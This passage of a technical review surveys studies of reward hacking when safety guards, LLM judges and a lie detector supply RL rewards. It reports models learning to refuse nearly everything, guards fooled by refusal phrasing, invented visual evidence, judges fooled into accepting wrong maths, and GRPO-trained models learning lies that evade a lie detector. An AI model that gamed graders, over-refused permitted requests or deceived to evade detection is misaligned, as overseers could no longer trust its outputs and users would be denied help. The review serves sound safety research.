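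The zero target preserves the original proportions even when they are bad. For the prompt that starts with 1% safe images and 4% missed violations, it would keep the mixture near 80% violations even if the generator could learn to do better. The regression also restrains the generator only if beta is large enough for the generator to reach the 1/beta target, and beta was too small for that in PRDP's main runs.

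## Safety classifiers as graders of language models

Developers train language models for safety in much the same way as they train image generators. The grader is usually a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a written safety policy. Guard models mostly filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but developers can also use their verdicts as training rewards.

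### From a verdict to a reward

A guard model takes the policy, the user's prompt and the response as input, then outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The trainer can convert the label into a score of 1 or 0. For a graded score, the trainer divides the probability the guard gave to "safe" by the sum of the probabilities it gave to the two labels. If "safe" has a probability of 0.72 and "unsafe" 0.08, the response scores 0.9.

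A refusal complies with almost any safety policy because it contains nothing harmful. A chatbot can already write refusals, and it can give one in response to any prompt. A generator rewarded only for safety can therefore get a perfect score by refusing everything.

The exponential tilt alone would not favor refusals over safe answers. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt 13% of the time, answers it safely 52% of the time and answers it harmfully 35% of the time. If the reward is pass-or-fail and both refusals and safe answers pass, the tilt removes the harmful answers and keeps the ratio of the other two, so refusals rise to 20%.

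Policy gradients can push a model further towards refusing because it chooses between refusing and answering in its first few words. Responses that open with a refusal receive an average reward of 1, and all others average 0.52/0.87, or about 0.6. Training therefore favours opening with a refusal until the model learns to write only safe answers.

### Guard-only and combined rewards

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) tested both kinds of reward on Qwen3-4B, a model that can write out its thinking before it answers. Qwen3Guard, the team's guard model, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also identifies whether a response is a refusal. The guard-only reward was 1 if the guard labeled both the thinking and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

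The combined reward adds a helpfulness score h from a separate grader, WorldPM:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the thinking or the answer is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If h is 3, a safe answer earns 3, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10, so refusing scores higher than answering unsafely but lower than answering safely.

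Training used only harmful requests for which eight sample responses included both safe and unsafe ones. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. The Qwen Team measured safety with a large language model, Qwen3-235B, and another guard, WildGuard, to avoid testing with the guard that supplied the reward. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers over a baseline's on ordinary difficult prompts.

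| Mode | Reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Without thinking | Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Without thinking | Combined | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With thinking | None (original model) | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With thinking | Guard only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
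| With thinking | Combined | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only reward raised refusals far above what a pass-or-fail tilt allows. Such a tilt never makes a passing answer less likely. By WildGuard's figures, the original model without thinking gave safe answers that weren't refusals at least 51.8% of the time, so refusals should have stayed below about 48%, or 65% by Qwen3-235B's stricter figures.

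Most test prompts were harmful, so a refusal rate of 96.6% does not by itself show over-refusal. The guard-only model lost only one or two points on Arena-Hard, and its scores on competition mathematics did not fall. It had apparently learned to refuse the kind of request it was trained on rather than all requests.

The combined reward cut refusals to about 5% or 6% and improved Arena-Hard scores, but Qwen3-235B still classified 13.5% of the trained model's responses as unsafe in non-thinking mode and 16.6% in thinking mode. Qwen3-235B is not a fully independent judge, because another version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. In thinking mode, the combined reward also lowered the trained model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

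### Guards that respond to refusal wording

Some guards partly judge a response by whether it sounds like a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, traced this to the guards' training data. In WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "harmless". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can learn that refusal wording means a response is safe, whatever else it contains.

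The percentages below are the shares of 282 harmful responses for which at least one of three refusal phrases changed a guard's verdict to "harmless". Unrelated sentences changed WildGuard's verdict on only 0.7% of responses.

| Guard | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 billion parameters | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 18.1% |
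| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 6.0% |
| Two guards trained on Aegis2 data | 5.6% and 4.9% |

Aegis2 includes safe responses that explain risks or offer alternatives, so safety and refusal wording are less closely linked in its data. The two guards trained on it were hardly more sensitive to refusal wording than to unrelated sentences. This fits the explanation, although the guards differ in other ways too.

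Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without retraining. In each guard, they switched off the internal components most responsible for it, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of those they examined. Across seven guards, the average rate of the error fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while overall accuracy at detecting harm hardly changed.

They did not train a generator on any of these guards, but a guard with this fault can reward refusal wording during training even when the response is harmful. A penalty for refusals would catch only some of these errors, because when Qwen3Guard's verdict on harm changed, it also relabelled the response as a refusal only 35% of the time in the smallest version and 19% in the largest.

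### Over-refusal, invented evidence and templates

A simple scoring rule can favour refusal even when it penalises refusing harmless questions. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards, all simple rules rather than guard models:

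- The outcome-only reward depends on whether the model refused and on the question's risk label.
- The answer-aware reward adds points for words shared with a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also adds points for naming things on a list of the image's contents, and subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The outcome-only reward is 3 for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering it. For a harmless question, it is 1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. If a model assigns probability p to a question being risky, its expected reward is 4.5p − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5p for answering, so refusing is better whenever p exceeds one third.

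The main training set had 415 harmless and 234 risky questions (36% risky). Refusing every question would earn an average reward of about 0.12, and answering every question would earn about −0.12. Answering only the harmless questions would earn about 2.04, but a model that cannot reliably tell the two kinds apart does better by refusing. A small length penalty adds to this advantage because refusals are short.

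A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, checked each response for hacking, such as an unnecessary refusal or a generic reply. The table gives the share of post-GRPO responses that it classified as hacking.

| Reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

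Larger models hacked less, but training with the outcome-only reward still made 54.9% of the largest model's responses worse than before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% for the answer-aware reward. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses, which suggests that training created new failures as well as leaving old ones in place.

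Including ambiguous questions in training and testing raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward. That reward was 2 for refusing an ambiguous question and 0.5 for answering it.

Rewarding visual evidence increased hacking at every size. Yao and colleagues explain that a model can earn this reward by naming things without basing its answer on the image. In a separate task about charts, where a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Both the task and the checker differed, so this comparison does not isolate the checker's effect. The judge's criteria for hacking in the safety task do not mention invented evidence, so the higher rates there only indirectly suggest that models invented it.

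Template collapse appeared in a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and subtracted 1 point for most other responses. The test compared GRPO with two other policy-gradient methods, RLOO and DAPO. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% for GRPO and 67% to 68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The refusal sentence gets the highest possible reward, so a low hacking rate may only mean that a method learns slowly.

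### Judge strength and the gap to the generator

A stronger judge should be harder to exploit, but its advantage over the generator might matter more than its strength. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* using school mathematics problems, whose answers are easy to check. Wang trained generators of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO and no KL penalty. The reward came from a language model that judged each solution without seeing the correct answer.

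The table gives the results for the smaller generator. AUC, measured before training, shows how well the judge ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The fooled fraction shows how much the judge's acceptance of wrong solutions later rises, from 0 for no rise to 1 if it accepts them all.

| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction late in training | Accuracy on new problems (0.33 at start) |
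|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 0.374 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 0.834 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.989 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.21 |

Even the best judge did not help this generator solve more problems. Rewarding it for correct answers brought no clear gain either, so the flat accuracy may be due to the short training. Rewarding the larger generator for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, but no judge clearly improved it.

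Across 12 pairings of judge and generator, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap between judge and generator. Judge strength therefore seems to matter more than the gap for how much hacking occurs.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the speed of hacking. One compared the small generator paired with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge to the larger generator paired with the 7-billion-parameter one. The first pair had the wider gap, so the gap theory predicted that hacking would start no sooner there. But that pair reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after 26 steps, while the second pair took 90. The other comparison also went against the theory, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

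Size alone is also a poor predictor of how often a judge is fooled. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with fooled fractions between 0.37 and 0.85, so a developer needs to test the particular judge.

### Checking a probabilistic judge

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, propose a procedure for such tests. They apply it to Jev, a commercial judge that answers a fixed question about a response, such as whether it is harmful, with a probability instead of text. Systems often trust a judge like this when it is confident and send uncertain cases to a stronger model. The dangerous errors are then confident misses, harmful responses that the judge confidently calls safe. The procedure has four stages:

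1. Fix the question to the judge and a confidence threshold before training. Above the threshold, here 0.93, the judge must be right at least 95% of the time on a small labelled set.
2. Measure its errors on existing responses that people have labelled.
3. Train a generator on the judge and track confident misses with other judges that play no part in the reward.
4. Have people check a sample of responses from the end of training.

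In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had similar rates of confident misses, and each missed about half of those 30, so the judges in an ensemble of the three would share many errors.

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. For harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. For other prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal, which discourages the models from refusing everything.

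The researchers track how many harmful responses Jev confidently passes and what share of all harmful responses these make up. In the main Llama run, with Qwen3Guard as the outside judge, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of responses to harmful prompts. Those that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, but their share of harmful responses rose from 14% to 18%. The rising share looks like exploitation, although users would have received fewer harmful responses, both those Jev confidently passed and the others. The number Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs that used its probability, seven of them significantly. Two of these runs used a KL weight ten times larger and a lower learning rate, and had a similar outcome.

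#### Pass-or-fail scores did worse

The researchers also turned Jev's probability into a pass-or-fail reward. Confident misses then rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. In theory, a pass-or-fail reward limits how far missed violations can spread, but that limit is loose for prompts where few responses pass.

GRPO also learns little from pass-or-fail scores. In 92% of groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses earned the same reward, compared with 70% to 75% under the graded reward. A response with a 49% probability of harm also earned as much as one with 1%, so training did not favor clearly safe responses over borderline ones. The rise in confident misses was significant only for health-related prompts, and the change on those prompts was not significant when gpt-oss-120b, the second outside judge, graded the responses.

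When WildGuard's probability was the reward, the rate of confident misses did not change under Qwen3Guard's labels, but under gpt-oss-120b's labels it rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Qwen3Guard rated only 18 of the 310 late responses behind this rise as unsafe, so an evaluation with only one outside judge could have missed the problem.

#### Safety, refusals and helpfulness

The table gives final results for two runs of each kind. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, and OR-Bench-Hard measures how often the model refuses safe prompts that look harmful. AlpacaEval gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model to the original.

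| Model | Reward | HarmBench | OR-Bench-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama | Jev, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama | Jev, pass or fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama | Jev, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Llama | WildGuard, probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
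| Qwen | None (original model) | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen | Jev, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen | Jev, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

Adding a helpfulness score for ordinary prompts restored most of the lost quality. Over-refusal remained a problem, especially for Qwen, even though the reward discouraged refusing ordinary and borderline prompts. Two runs of the same condition often differed more than the conditions differed from each other, so small differences in the table are weak evidence of a real effect.

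In the human check, only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged were harmful. But the two annotators agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and a third of these responses were harmful according to at least one of them. In the whole sample, ten confidently passed responses counted as harmful. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model that would have handled uncertain cases, caught none of them, and two frontier models caught one each.

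### Training with a lie detector

The closest test of how the training method affects exploitation concerns honesty rather than harm. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO or DPO, using labels from one imperfect lie detector.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each has background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's finance chief asks a chatbot about recent problems. The truthful answer reports that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer denies that anything happened.

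Cundy and Gleave trained a simple classifier on 5% of the data to detect lies from Llama's internal activations, then used it to help label the rest. They assigned a truthful answer a value of 1, an undetected lie 2, and a detected lie −1, to represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it. Each label is a random choice between answers, and an answer's odds of being chosen grow exponentially with its value. An undetected lie is therefore chosen over the truth 73% of the time. Cundy and Gleave say that a detected lie is chosen 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%.

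DPO trained the generator directly on these labelled pairs. For GRPO, the researchers first trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to score eight new answers from the generator for each question. Neither method used the detector after the pairs were labelled.

#### Detector accuracy

The results depended strongly on the share of lies the detector caught. GPT-4o labeled the trained models' answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time.

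| Training | Lies caught by the detector | KL weight | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90% |
| GRPO | about 68% | largest tested | close to 0% |
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | all tested | below 10% |

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments with GRPO, deception rose abruptly to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 60% to 75% of lies, with the threshold varying by experiment. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

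The generator trained with GRPO must have learned to favour the kinds of lie that the detector misses, not just to lie more often. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a generator that lies without regard to detection receives an average reward of 2 − 3t, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Such lying therefore gives a higher reward only if t is below one third. At a detection rate of 57%, its average reward would be about 0.29, yet 93% of answers were lies. The original detector caught very few of the trained model's lies.

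#### Exploration

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces the ones the reward model scores highly. DPO trains on one fixed pair per question, which makes it hard to learn which features of a lie help it avoid detection. The DPO model mostly learned how often the labels favoured lies. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels favoured the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the model lied in 15% of its answers.

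GRPO became more deceptive with a better reward model, which reproduced the labels more faithfully, including the detector's mistakes. With a reward model trained on the exact values instead of the random choices, GRPO became honest only when the detector caught about 75% of lies, up from about 60% with the ordinary reward model. Varying model size from 1 to 8 billion parameters made no clear difference, and all three sizes became mostly honest when the detector caught over 90% of lies.

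#### KL strength

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger KL penalty reduced deception under GRPO to near zero. With weak penalties, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the weakest penalty they all followed one template. The stronger penalty worked because it kept the model close to a reference model that was already mostly honest. If the reference model were less honest, the same penalty would help preserve the lies.

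With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the penalty mattered much less, and the exponential tilt suggests that it was not the main source of honesty. An undetected lie is worth one point more than the truth, so at the default penalty weight of 0.1 the tilt multiplies its odds by exp(10), or about 22,000. An ideal learner that could identify which lies would pass would nearly always lie, even if few lies passed. The model trained with GRPO stayed honest because, as Cundy and Gleave also suggest, the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to recognise them.

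They report that the KL weight made no significant difference for DPO, but they tested this only with a detector that caught about 90% of lies. At that detection rate, the weight mattered little for GRPO too.

Raising the detection rate also causes more false alarms. To catch over 99% of lies, the detector had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiments, expensive reviewers corrected these false alarms. In a preliminary test without reviewers, which is closer to using a guard model directly as the reward, deception under GRPO rose again when the detection rate exceeded 90%. False alarms may have helped the reward model learn what triggers the detector.

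#### DPO and reward-difference regression

DPO cancels the exponential tilt's normaliser as reward-difference regression does, but it learns from choices instead of scores. With s for the log-ratios of the preferred answer w and the rejected answer l, DPO's loss is

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(s_w-s_l)}}$$

If reviewers judged every pair many times by this experiment's choice rule, the two losses would have the same ideal solution, a log-ratio gap equal to the difference in value divided by beta. With only one choice per pair, ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap.

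The version of DPO in this study is closer to regression than standard DPO is. It treats each choice as 95% certain, which on its own would stop the gap at ln(0.95/0.05)/β, or about 2.9/β. A second term raises the probability of the preferred answer. Regression on the true values would set the target gap at 1/β when an undetected lie is preferred to the truth and at 2/β when the truth is preferred to a detected lie.

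The more important difference is that DPO trained on a fixed collection of answers written by other language models, while PRDP and most other regression methods for images keep generating and scoring new outputs. These methods explore as GRPO does, and their first update on fresh samples is a policy gradient. PRDP earned much higher rewards when trained on fresh images than on a fixed collection.

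The low deception rates under DPO are therefore better evidence for training on fixed data than for regression. Even that is uncertain, because GRPO also differed from DPO in its loss and its use of a separate reward model. Cundy and Gleave did not test regression on fresh answers, and it could produce as much deception as GRPO when the detector is weak and the KL penalty is small.
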